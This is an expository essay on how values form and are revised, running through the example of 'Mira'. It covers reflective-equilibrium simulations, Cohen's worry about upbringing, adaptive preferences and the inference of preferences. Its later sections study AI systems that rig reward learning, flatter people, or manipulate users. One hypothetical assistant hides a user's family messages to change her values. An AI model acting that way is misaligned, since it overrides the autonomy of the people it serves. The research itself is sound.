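Freivogel randomly generated 13,000 sets of logical connections among seven sentences and their negations. He ran the program twice on each set, with different random starting commitments. He counted only results with the highest possible score and a theory that matched the commitments exactly. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one such result.

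Of these starting points, 77 per cent led to only one result. The rest could lead to several, because the program chose at random when two options had equal scores. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points had a single result, and the two results matched in 648 of those pairs, or 27 per cent. The 27 per cent figure is the relevant one for the two Miras, since they would begin to reflect with different commitments.

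Reflection made the positions more alike. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement on every sentence, the average similarity within pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.57. The share of pairs that could be combined without contradiction rose from 7 to 31 per cent. This second increase is weaker evidence of convergence, because many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves and so could not be combined with anything. The program removes such contradictions whether or not it brings the positions closer together.

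In another test, Freivogel took 30 sets of connections and tried all 2,186 possible starting positions in each. Typically, 870 of these positions led to a result that he counted, but there were only 22 different results, so reflection had ruled out most combinations of views. Yet in all 30 sets, each of the seven sentences was accepted in at least one result and rejected in at least one other, depending on the starting position.

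Freivogel also tried other weights. The table shows three of his five combinations.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Starting points with only one result | Pairs with the same result | Average similarity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 0.54 → 0.55 |

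Pairs agreed most often when the program gave systematicity a high weight. When it gave a high weight to preserving its starting commitments and a low weight to systematicity, reflection hardly brought the pairs closer together.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, later tested the original model and three variants under a wide range of conditions. The results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and Freivogel and Cacean could not say in general how well any of the variants performs.

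We can't treat 27 per cent as the probability that two Miras would agree, because the sentences in the simulations have no content, and nobody knows what weights a person would use or whether people reflect in this way at all. But the model does show that (c) is possible in one respect, since the two runs in a pair often end in different places even though both have access to the same arguments and never make a logical mistake.

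### Taking one case at a time

People don't usually have every relevant case available when they start to reflect. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a rival model in which simulated people, or agents, consider cases one after another. Each case is a list of yes-or-no answers. An agent's rule is a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it.

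Suppose Mira asks four questions about a parent: did he raise the child, is he ill, is he poor, and has he asked for help? Her central case is a sick, poor father who raised his daughter and hasn't asked for help (YYYN). Her rule is that a child owes a home to any parent whose answers differ from his in at most one place. She then meets a sick, poor stepfather who didn't raise the child but has asked for help (NYYY). He differs in two answers, so the rule doesn't cover him, but she feels the child should take him in.

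Mira could ignore this feeling, put off the decision, loosen the limit or change the central case. If she changes the central case, either NYYN or YYYY would include the stepfather and still cover her original case. Then a healthy, poor father who raised his daughter (YNYY) asks for help. He differs from YYYY in one answer and from NYYN in three, so Mira would accept him if she had chosen YYYY and turn him away if she had chosen NYYN, even though both were equally good ways of including the stepfather.

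Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents. When the agents began with different rules, they ended with nearly ten different equilibria on average. Agents that began with the same rule agreed more, but they could still diverge, and they diverged more if they met the cases in different orders. Agents with more intuitions about cases also disagreed more, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule gave them another chance to choose differently. Agents agreed most when they shared a starting rule, an order of cases, a way of handling conflicts and a view of which features mattered most.

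The model makes lasting disagreement more likely than it might be in real life, because its agents never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Mira could reconsider the stepfather's case after meeting the healthy father, notice that she had chosen her rule arbitrarily, and change it. The agents also never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach a shared equilibrium partly because their members talk and have institutions, such as legal precedent, that commit everyone to earlier decisions. But precedent can make judges agree even if the first decision was wrong, and two courts that began with different rulings could end up with opposite views, each held unanimously.

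## Whether the origin of a value counts against it

Mira, who grew up in a village, is forty when her mother tells her that a couple from the city almost adopted her in her first week. Mira imagines growing up with them. She would have held the opposite view of what a daughter owes her parents, and been just as sure of it. More reflection may not settle which view is right, since both versions of her could reflect carefully and still disagree. Does she now have a reason to doubt her own view?

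### Cohen's twins

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that the origin of a value might count against it. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he describes growing up in the communist movement in Montreal and remaining a committed egalitarian as an adult. He says it would disturb his confidence to discover an identical twin who had grown up in a more moderate home and was comfortable with some inequality, even if the twin had no new argument.

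Cohen also imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, neither can persuade the other, because each has heard the other's arguments before and learned how to answer them. Then they realise that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped faiths. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for them to keep the beliefs they disagree about. It doesn't challenge their shared belief in Christianity, but meeting a Jewish triplet would, and meeting an atheist quadruplet would challenge their belief in God. Most of us have no twin, but Cohen thinks one we can plausibly imagine should trouble us as much as a real one.

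He accepts that each sister may have thought hard about her faith and found good reasons for it, but he attributes the difference between them to their upbringing, not to the quality of their evidence or reasoning. Someone who believes the earth is round might also have believed it was flat if his parents had taught him so, but he is in a better position because he can point to overwhelming evidence that they would have been wrong.

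Cohen found the same problem in his own academic work. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because moving to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean ("All bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic ones, whose truth depends on more than that. He then read an article by the Harvard philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who denied the distinction. Cohen worked through Quine's arguments and rejected them. But most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine, and Cohen could not believe this was a coincidence. He concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

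His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. In many cases, people can come to see that they hold a belief because of how they were brought up, and that their upbringing gave them no better grounds than the other side has.
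4. Such beliefs are therefore irrational.

Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound. He found its premises hard to fault but also found it hard to accept the implication that so many thoughtful people are irrational. One possible reply is that people know the case for their own side in more depth. Oxford may well have taught Cohen a deeper defence of the distinction than he would have heard at Harvard. But he could assume that Harvard taught an equally deep case against it, so this reply did not help him.

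The political philosopher Brian Barry offered a counterexample that is closer to the disagreement between the two Miras. Two people see the same play and agree about its merits and faults, but they disagree about how good it is because they weigh them differently. Neither seems irrational. Cohen replied that they can comfortably go on disagreeing if each thinks he is the better judge of plays. But he found it peculiar for them to persist if they both attribute the disagreement to their different backgrounds.

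### When an origin is evidence of a mistake

Sometimes the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both explains and supports the belief. Mira's village upbringing explains her view of family duty without supporting it. But it does not count against the view either, unless it shows that something went wrong in how she formed it.

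According to Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), White accepts that Cohen has reason to worry but argues that a belief's origin casts doubt on it only through something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people considered the same arguments and rejected them, or would have. The accident that took him to Oxford gives him no further reason for doubt. White also warns against demanding that people establish their own reliability without using any of the reasoning in question, a standard that hardly any belief could meet.

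Vavova agrees that a belief's origin is not a problem in itself, but denies that the worry about origins is always about disagreement. If a dictator brainwashed everybody in the same way, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. She proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that does not rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it.

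Her main example is a thought experiment. You read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that they showed half the participants hidden images that made them misread the data, but they cannot say which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that pets obviously help, so you must not have been shown the images. You have a specific reason to think there is an even chance that the images distorted your judgement, beyond the general possibility that anyone might be wrong about anything.

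Vavova thinks that Cohen probably did have a reason to doubt his view. Leaving the distinction itself aside, he considered the two universities equally good at training philosophers, yet they had led their students to opposite conclusions. If he had known that Quine was spellbinding and the Oxford philosopher A. J. Ayer was a bore, he could have kept his belief on the suspicion that Harvard students were more likely to follow their teacher uncritically.

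How confident Mira can be in her answer depends on how reliable the two upbringings are. Suppose the question of whether a daughter owes her parents a home has a true answer, yes or no. Suppose also that a village upbringing and a city upbringing each lead to that answer 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The chance that the village is right and the city wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of the reverse is the same. So once Mira knows that the two upbringings give different answers, the chance that hers is right falls from 90 to 50 per cent. If a city upbringing is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance that only the village is right is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance that only the city is right is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. She can then still be about 86 per cent confident (0.36 / 0.42). But she needs some way of estimating how reliable each upbringing is other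 than counting how often it agrees with her.

Mira will rarely have such figures. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning where a belief came from is a cause for worry but does not justify giving the belief up. Learning this can still be a reason to investigate. Mira could spend time with families who live the way city Mira would have, and find out whether their parents are as lonely as the villagers suppose.

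### If there is no truth to miss

In judging Cohen, Vavova assumes there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound. I make a similar assumption about family duty in my calculation.

If no such fact exists apart from what people care about, neither upbringing can leave a person mistaken about it. Nobody has a reason to doubt her native language just because she would have spoken another one if she had grown up abroad, and village Mira might see her values the same way. Cohen's reply would also not apply to Barry's playgoers if there were no correct weight to give to a play's merits.

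This makes the worry most serious for people who believe in moral truths, such as village Mira, who thinks God commands children to care for their parents. If there is a truth about this, her upbringing could have led her away from it. If she stopped believing in moral truths, she would lose this reason for doubt, but she could no longer say that city Mira had overlooked a fact. She could still hold her view of family duty as an ideal in Gibbard's sense.

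Learning where a value came from can reveal other mistakes even if there are no truths about value. Village Mira's hatred of the people across the river came from a false story about a well, and she would give it up if she knew the story was false. Learning a value's origin can also show that it conflicts with a person's own standards. Suppose Mira believes family duties should be fair, then discovers that her great-uncles made housing the old a daughter's job because they did not want to do it themselves. She may decide that her brother owes their parents a home as much as she does.

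A value is harder to check when all of a person's other values depend on it. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess the distinction independently, he would have to set aside everything he believes, and he would then have nothing to assess it by. Vavova concludes that he need not revise his belief in it. Someone whose other values all rest on loyalty to her family might be in a similar position. She would have no independent reason to doubt her loyalty, but someone whose other values all rest on personal freedom could say the same about freedom.

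### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to a restricted set of options. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one has. The fox does not choose to stop wanting the grapes, and he does not notice why he has stopped. Making the missing option available can show whether a preference is adaptive. If the branch were lowered, a fox who had tasted the grapes and disliked them would still leave them alone, while a fox who had only adjusted might want them again.

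The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He argued that people who have long been deprived may learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so measuring welfare by satisfied desires will make their lives look better than they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he described a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were particularly deprived. The widows may have come to expect less of their bodies, which would change what they counted as ill health but does not show that they cared less about being well.

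Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in India who had put up with violent husbands, lower pay than men or chronic hunger, and did not always think anyone had wronged them. Some began to object after meeting other women in the same position or learning that they had legal rights. Nussbaum concludes that what people say they want is not enough to establish what a just society owes them.

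Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that an outsider can easily mistake a sensible compromise for a damaged preference. A woman who gives her husband the best food may want to eat well as much as anyone does, but know that he will stop supporting her children if she complains. She has to choose between two things she values. Teaching her to value herself more would not give her better options, but an income might. Khader still thinks some preferences deserve scrutiny, but she wants aid workers to question them together with the people who hold them instead of assuming that poor people cannot judge their own lives.

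### Three tests for a bad origin

These writers suggest three signs that a value has a defective origin: it arose when the person's options were restricted, she would reject the process that produced it if she knew about it, or it harms her basic flourishing, such as her health and safety.

Restricted options cannot be enough to discredit a value. Suppose a mountaineer loses the use of her legs and, over several years, comes to love choral singing more than she ever loved climbing. She would never have joined a choir if she could still climb, and she might go back to the mountains if a surgeon cured her. Her love of singing is adaptive in Elster's sense, but it is hard to see what is wrong with it. Every childhood also closes off most other lives. Village Mira could not grow up among strangers from thirty countries, nor city Mira with her grandparents down the hall, so this test would count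 against the values of both.

The test of whether a person would reject the process that formed her value relies on her own judgment, but the result depends on when we ask her. A sect that trains a recruit to love obedience may also train him to be grateful for the training, so that he approves of it all even after reading a full account of its methods. A value that seems sound can also fail the test. A surgeon realises at fifty that she went into medicine only to humiliate her brother, and she is ashamed of it. But she has cared about her patients for twenty years, and disliking how that began gives her no reason to stop.

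Harm to basic flourishing is easier to observe, and both Miras would agree that hunger and disease are bad. But a doctor who leaves a comfortable post to work in an epidemic, knowing that she may well die, has a value that endangers her health, even though she had plenty of options and nobody deceived her. A test based on harm alone depends on what a person values, not on how she came to value it. Khader's own account avoids this problem by considering both harm and the conditions in which a preference developed. It doesn't count against the doctor's value, but it does count against village Mira's if she gives her share of the grain to her mother after a failed harvest. Mira is hungry and has few options, but she may still be doing exactly what she would choose on reflection.

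Each test is better for identifying preferences to examine more closely than for deciding whether they are defective. If a woman's preference is harmful and arose when she had no alternative, it makes sense to offer her one and see what she does. If she refuses it after a real chance to try it, the case for calling her preference defective is much weaker.

### Changing one's values legitimately

Nora Ammann, who has written about how AI could change people's values, proposes judging a change in values by how it happened instead of by its result, because the change also alters the standard by which the person would judge it. For example, someone who has just come to love jazz will naturally think the change was an improvement.

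In one of Ammann's examples, jazz bores Daniel, but he suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to concerts and gradually comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it too, but only because she joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, because Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, while the cult deprived Elsa of most of that control. A third case, Finley's, is somewhere in between. A website keeps recommending videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to change, and the company chose its recommendations mainly to make money.

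By this standard, some changes that everyone would later welcome are illegitimate. Ammann would not press a button that instantly made everybody peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She accepts that her rule may sometimes prevent a good change, because she thinks abandoning it would risk much worse changes. One could also object that some worthwhile changes require commitment because it is dangerous to stop halfway.

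Ammann's account is least helpful about early childhood. Mira did not direct the process that formed her first values, and she had no earlier values to correct it with. If self-determination were required from the start, nobody's values would be legitimate. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and says it still has to deal with parenting and education. A more modest requirement would be that an upbringing leave a child able to question it later. A strict village could meet that requirement, and a permissive city family that ridiculed every religious question might not.

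### Four ways to stop eating meat

Suppose that Mira's neighbour Tomas comes to care about the suffering of animals for its own sake and stops eating meat. It could happen in any of these ways:

| What happens | Did he choose to change? | Could he have stopped partway? | What did he learn about animals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fourteen he takes a compulsory course on animal minds | No | He could disagree but not leave | The evidence, and arguments on both sides |
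| He shares a house with a friend who rescues hens | He chose only the friend | Yes | What hens are like to live with |
| He joins a commune that keeps him short of sleep and punishes doubt | He chose only to join | Hardly | What its leaders wanted him to hear |
| He takes a pill that he knows will make him care permanently | Yes | No | Nothing |

The commune does badly in every column, but the other three cases have no simple order. If consent matters most, the pill is better than the course. Yet many people would trust the value more if it came from the course, because Tomas learned something about animals there that could justify it. Self-determination doesn't explain this greater trust. In the case of his friend, Tomas heard little argument, but he could learn about hens by living with them, and he could have moved out.

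A value can also gain better support than it began with. If Tomas took the pill and then spent five years working on farms and reading people who disagreed with him, he would have reasons for his concern that the pill did not give him. The same might be true if he left the commune, but he would have to be more careful, because the commune may have changed how he weighs arguments as well as what he cares about. If so, his later thinking could repeat the commune's mistakes.

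The commune's methods do not make Tomas's concern for animals wrong, since he could have reached the same concern in a classroom. They mean only that the fact that he came to hold this value there is no evidence for it. Mira can apply the same reasoning to her own past. She can discard her hatred of the people across the river because it came from a lie, and she should be suspicious of any value that an adult beat into her. But suppose that her view of family duty came from parents who loved her, answered her questions and would have let her leave, and that city Mira learned the opposite view from parents who did the same. Their histories then give neither of them a reason to defer to the other. To rule out one of these upbringings, someone would have to find a fault in it without assuming that the other had taught the right values.

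## Inferring a person's values from choices and statements

Mira's doctor, her daughter and the designer of her phone's software cannot observe her values directly. They have to work them out from what she does and says, and the usual way is to run a model of choice backwards. The observer assumes some account of how values and beliefs produce behaviour, then looks for the values that best explain the behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write this as

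P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ is a description of a possible person, including what she values and believes, and a is the series of actions the observer saw. P(θ) is how likely the description seemed before the observer saw those actions, and P(a | θ) is how likely such a person would be to take them. The observer multiplies the two for every description, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

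To calculate P(a | θ), the observer needs a rule for how the person chooses. A common rule makes the probability of choosing each option proportional to e^(αU), where U is how much the person values that option and α is how reliably she picks what she values more. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and as α increases, the probability that she picks the option she values most approaches 1.

Suppose city Mira can spend a free Sunday with her parents or on her business. She may value the visit at 2 and the work at 1, or the other way round, and the observer initially considers the two equally likely. If α is 1, she will choose the visit with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, if she values it more, and with probability 0.27 if she values the work more. She visits her parents on three Sundays out of four and works on the other. Each visit multiplies the odds that she values visits more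 by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and the working Sunday divides them by the same number. The final odds are about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. If the observer had assumed that α was 0.1, the same four Sundays would have raised the probability to only 55 per cent.

People also make systematic mistakes. Many would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Someone with this bias may set off for a vegetarian café but give in to temptation when she passes a doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers preferences from choices and allows for such temptation. From three trips, two of which ended at the doughnut shop, it estimated a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A program that allowed only for random error would have concluded that she preferred doughnuts.

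Developers of language models also infer preferences, on a much larger scale. In the basic procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), they collect data on which answers people prefer, train a "reward model" to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Lambert calls the score at best a proxy for the real objective.

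### When the person is still learning

Imagine that village Mira moves to the city at forty. She refuses the first five safe loans she is offered and accepts the next five. An observer who assumes that nothing about her has changed will let the refusals and acceptances cancel out, and will learn nothing about whether she likes to borrow. She may have cared about security all along and gradually learned that city lenders don't seize land, or she may have come to care less about security. Either way, an average of her early and late choices doesn't describe her at either time.

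Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured how badly ignoring learning can mislead an observer. They simulated people moving around a five-by-five grid with two reward squares, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4. The observing program started by giving each of the 25 possible sets of preferences a probability of 4 per cent. The simulated people began without knowing how the grid worked and improved by trial and error. A program that wrongly assumed they had nothing left to learn was misled most by their early attempts, and after 181 attempts it gave their true preferences a probability barely above 4 per cent.

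A program that allowed for people's learning usually did much better, even when it was wrong about the details of how they learn. For one type of learner, it gave the true preferences a probability of at least 20 per cent under most of the assumptions Giles and Chan tried.

A beginner sometimes reveals more than an expert. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, a person chooses between two actions, each equally likely to lead to an apple or a banana. An expert who knows the odds has no reason to favour either action, so her choices don't show which fruit she prefers. A beginner who gets an apple and immediately repeats the action probably enjoyed the apple.

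These simulated people had fixed preferences and learned only about the effects of their actions. Mira's values may change too, and a change in her choices can look the same whether her values changed or she learned more about what her actions do. Giles and Chan's results support the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording their choices. This works for a computer game, but an observer who wants to know what Mira valued before the city changed her needs to keep her early choices.

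### Values and mistakes

Now suppose Mira has stopped changing and the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the observer still could not infer her values from this knowledge alone.

One model divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a villager named Mira never borrows money. She may hate debt and be good at avoiding it, she may love debt but always do what she wants least, or she may want nothing at all and refuse out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing her further can't distinguish them.

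The formula e^(αU) gives the same result, because the product αU stays the same if α and U both change sign. A Mira who values work more than visits, but has an α of −1, will visit her parents with probability 0.73, just like the Mira who values visits more and has an α of 1. If the observer initially thinks both kinds of Mira are possible, watching her for a thousand Sundays won't change their relative odds.

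Suppose someone wants to help Mira but makes no assumption about how rational she is. Whatever the helper does, the result will be very bad according to some set of values that fits everything she has ever done. By those values, it will fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall that any plan could produce under any values.

One might hope to rule out the perverse explanation because it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By that standard, the perverse Mira is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, because a programmer only has to add two minus signs. It is also easy to describe a Mira who wants exactly what she does at every moment, including missing her train. That takes a program for her behaviour and a line or two more. The explanation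 most of us would accept also has to specify which of her acts were mistakes, and how large each mistake was, so it is probably longer. (Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the simple explanations for any reasonable programming language. They support the last point with arguments but have no proof.)

To get an answer, the observer has to add assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. If the observer assumes that Mira gets what she wants more often than chance would allow, α must be positive, which rules out the perverse Mira. To also rule out the Mira who wants to miss her train, the observer could assume that people care about fairly general things, such as getting home, and sometimes fail to get them. Evans and colleagues make an assumption of this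 kind when they treat a visit to the doughnut shop as giving in to temptation, though somebody else could treat it as a sincere wish for a doughnut.

It can also help to know how a person reached a decision. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which probably wins, but Bob has been betting as if he had something better. She calls. She may have judged his hand by the cards, expected to win, and wanted his money. Or she may have judged it by his confidence and called even though she expected to lose, perhaps because she likes him and hoped to flatter him. An observer who could inspect her reasoning could tell which, but would first have to know which processes in her brain represent Bob's cards and which represent his confidence.

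People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share many assumptions, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the conclusion depends on the observer's life history as well as Mira's. When city Mira starts a second business after losing the first, a villager may think she is reckless, while her business partner may think she loves the work.

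### How the question affects the answer

Mira's answers about what she values are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires assuming that she is sincere and knows her own mind, even if asking her seems easier than studying her choices. She may not have a settled answer, and even an irrelevant number can change how much a person says she would pay for something.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could change participants' answers without changing the participants' goals. Participants learned a game in which they drove a delivery vehicle, losing a point for every move and gaining one for every coin and 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. Because the experimenters had taught the scoring, they knew what goal the participants were supposed to have in mind.

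We can compare routes in at least two sensible ways, by the points so far or by the final total if the driver then goes straight to the destination. Suppose one route takes three moves and collects two coins, which gives −1 point, but ends eight moves from the destination. Another takes three moves and collects nothing, which gives −3, but ends three moves away. The first route has more points so far, but it would finish with −1 − 8 + 50 = 41 points, while the second would finish with −3 − 3 + 50 = 44. The second route is therefore the better decision.

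In one experiment, some participants saw the points each route had earned, others saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use these figures, but their answers moved towards the comparison that matched the figures they saw. Training people to compare routes in one of these ways also moved their answers towards that comparison, and changing the wording of the question had some effect.

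When participants who had trained on the delivery game went on to judge routes in a different game, the training still affected those who had learned to add up points, but not those who had learned to judge decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that judging decisions, the harder method, had tired the second group out.

The researchers hope to use such influence to make inference more accurate, because a program learns people's goals better when they answer the way it assumes. Showing people the figures generally did improve inference. But after the researchers trained people to add up points, the program inferred their goals comparatively poorly, even though their answers fitted its assumptions better.

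Mira could give opposite answers to two questions about her first business without any change in her values. She may say that the year she started it did not go well, because she lost her savings, but that she decided well. A program that treated these as answers to the same question would infer from the first that she regrets taking risks and from the second that she values taking them.

### When the learner can change the person

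All these observers could misunderstand Mira, but they had nothing to gain by changing her. A system that learns a person's goals while pursuing them may earn more reward by steering her towards goals that are easier to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer. The child will get a reward of 10 if she aims to be a banker and 1 if she aims to be a doctor, because banking is the easier goal to achieve.

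If the mother is sure to recommend banking and the father medicine, a child who knows this and wants a high reward will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable, because the learner's actions affect what it can expect to learn. Suppose instead that both parents would recommend the same career, but the child doesn't know which. The learning is then uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals a fact that the child cannot change.

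Learning can be unriggable but still influenceable. If each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other, the chance of banking is a half whichever parent the child asks. The child can't change these odds, but whenever the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides its career. This influence can be a problem. For example, a coin toss might decide which side a chess player takes and give it the goal of winning with that side. If the player arranges before the toss to receive the opposite goal, each goal is still equally likely, but the player will always be trying to lose, which is much easier.

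A learner that can rig the learning process may do things that are bad for every goal it might have. Suppose the mother recommends banking, the father recommends medicine, and the child loses a point by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 points from banking and only 1 from medicine. Yet asking the father would have scored one point higher under either the banker's reward or the doctor's. A learner may also avoid asking at all. In one simulation, both parents would have recommended medicine, but the learner took the banker's money without asking because, until it asked, it could still count half of the banker's reward.

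Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. If a designer tells a system to pursue whatever goal will be in a certain envelope in an hour, the system can write an easy goal and put it in the envelope. If the designer instead specifies the goal that *would have been* in the envelope if nobody had switched the system on, the system gains nothing by changing the envelope's contents.

A designer could similarly tell a system to serve the values Mira would have had without the system. It would then have no reason to change her values to make its task easier. But it would give authority to whatever values she would have got from her village, her friends and chance. And if lasting values depend on history, the designer has to choose a history before the system has a definite answer to learn. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can adjust while it runs will almost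 certainly be riggable, so a designer may have to give up some ability to correct it.

### Initial, current or final values

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose evaluations can change. At each step, the world and the person are each in some state, and the AI system's actions can affect both. Each state of the person has its own scores for everything the system might do, so a designer has to decide which states' scores to add up.

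Here is an example with invented numbers. An assistant on village Mira's phone will work with her for three months. If it helps her run the household, she keeps her village values. If it introduces her to traders, she comes to admire them and has city values from the second month. The assistant could also hide her family's messages and praise ambition until she adopts city values in the third month. Doing nothing scores 0 by either set of values.

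| What the assistant does | Score per month by village values | Score per month by city values | Total by initial values | Total by the values she has each month | Total by final values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with the household | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Introduces her to traders | 1 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| Hides her family's messages | −2 | 6 | −6 | 2 | 18 |

An assistant that serves Mira's initial values will help with the household. If it maximizes the sum of her evaluations of each month as she lives it, it will introduce her to the traders, because those evaluations then total 11 (1 + 5 + 5). If it serves her final values, it will hide the messages, because doing so turns her into the person who is most satisfied with what happened.

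Carroll and colleagues find rough counterparts of all three objectives in existing methods. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time serves the values that users have at each moment. A developer who learns a person's preferences once and then trains a system to satisfy them serves the person's initial values. In the standard training procedure for language models, people judge an answer after they have read it, which is closer to serving their final values. This procedure gives the model an incentive to win people over by any means that works, including flattery.

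Serving a person's initial values has problems too. If a man already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him such theories and will try to draw him back if he starts to lose interest. Serving initial values can also harm the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

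They also compare five other objectives. A system could serve the values a person would have had without it, much like the counterfactual remedy above. It could serve her current values, but only in ways that leave their development unchanged. It could look only one step ahead, so that it never plans to change her, but it might then choose clickbait that pleases her now and disappoints her later. A designer could also choose one set of values as the right one, such as those she would reach on reflection, but would need a way to identify those values.

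The remaining proposal is to take only actions that score at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to have. In the example, this rules out hiding the messages, which scores below 0 under village values. It allows both the household help and the introductions but gives no way to choose between them. In other cases it allows only doing nothing. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob would hate to see conspiracy theories as he is now but would want to see them if he had already come to believe them, so the only permitted option is to leave him alone.

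Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. Their simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would. Their "state of the person" includes beliefs and emotions as well as values. If Bob changes only because he believes false stories, accurate information could settle the conflict between his two selves. The conflict is harder to settle when both selves know the facts but want different things. To choose between the two selves, a designer would have to decide which changes in values are legitimate.

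These incentives matter more if systems can change people's views substantially. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, in which 19 language models argued for positions on political issues. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with one of the models, somewhat more than a third of the original effect remained. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

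These are large effects for a single conversation, but agreement with a policy is not a value. Since factual claims accounted for much of the effect, many participants probably changed their beliefs about what a policy would do without changing what they cared about. To show a change in values, researchers would have to correct any false claims and find that people still wanted something different from what they wanted before.

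A change in belief can still change a person's values later. An assistant might persuade village Mira that a loan is safe without affecting her view of what a daughter owes her parents. But if she uses the loan to open a shop in the city, she will spend the next ten years among people who don't share that view.

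## Extrapolating a person's values when the endpoints differ

A designer could try to avoid choosing between Mira's past, present and future values by aiming at what she would want on reflection. But suppose a system can predict how village Mira would think after any course of study and experience, and its predictions differ depending on what she learns first. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a very powerful AI, includes some rules for this situation.

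### The proposal clause by clause

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision, which is what she actually chooses, from her volition, which is what she would want after extrapolation. He proposes that the AI should start by estimating the volition of humanity as a whole, and he describes what this involves in a series of short clauses:

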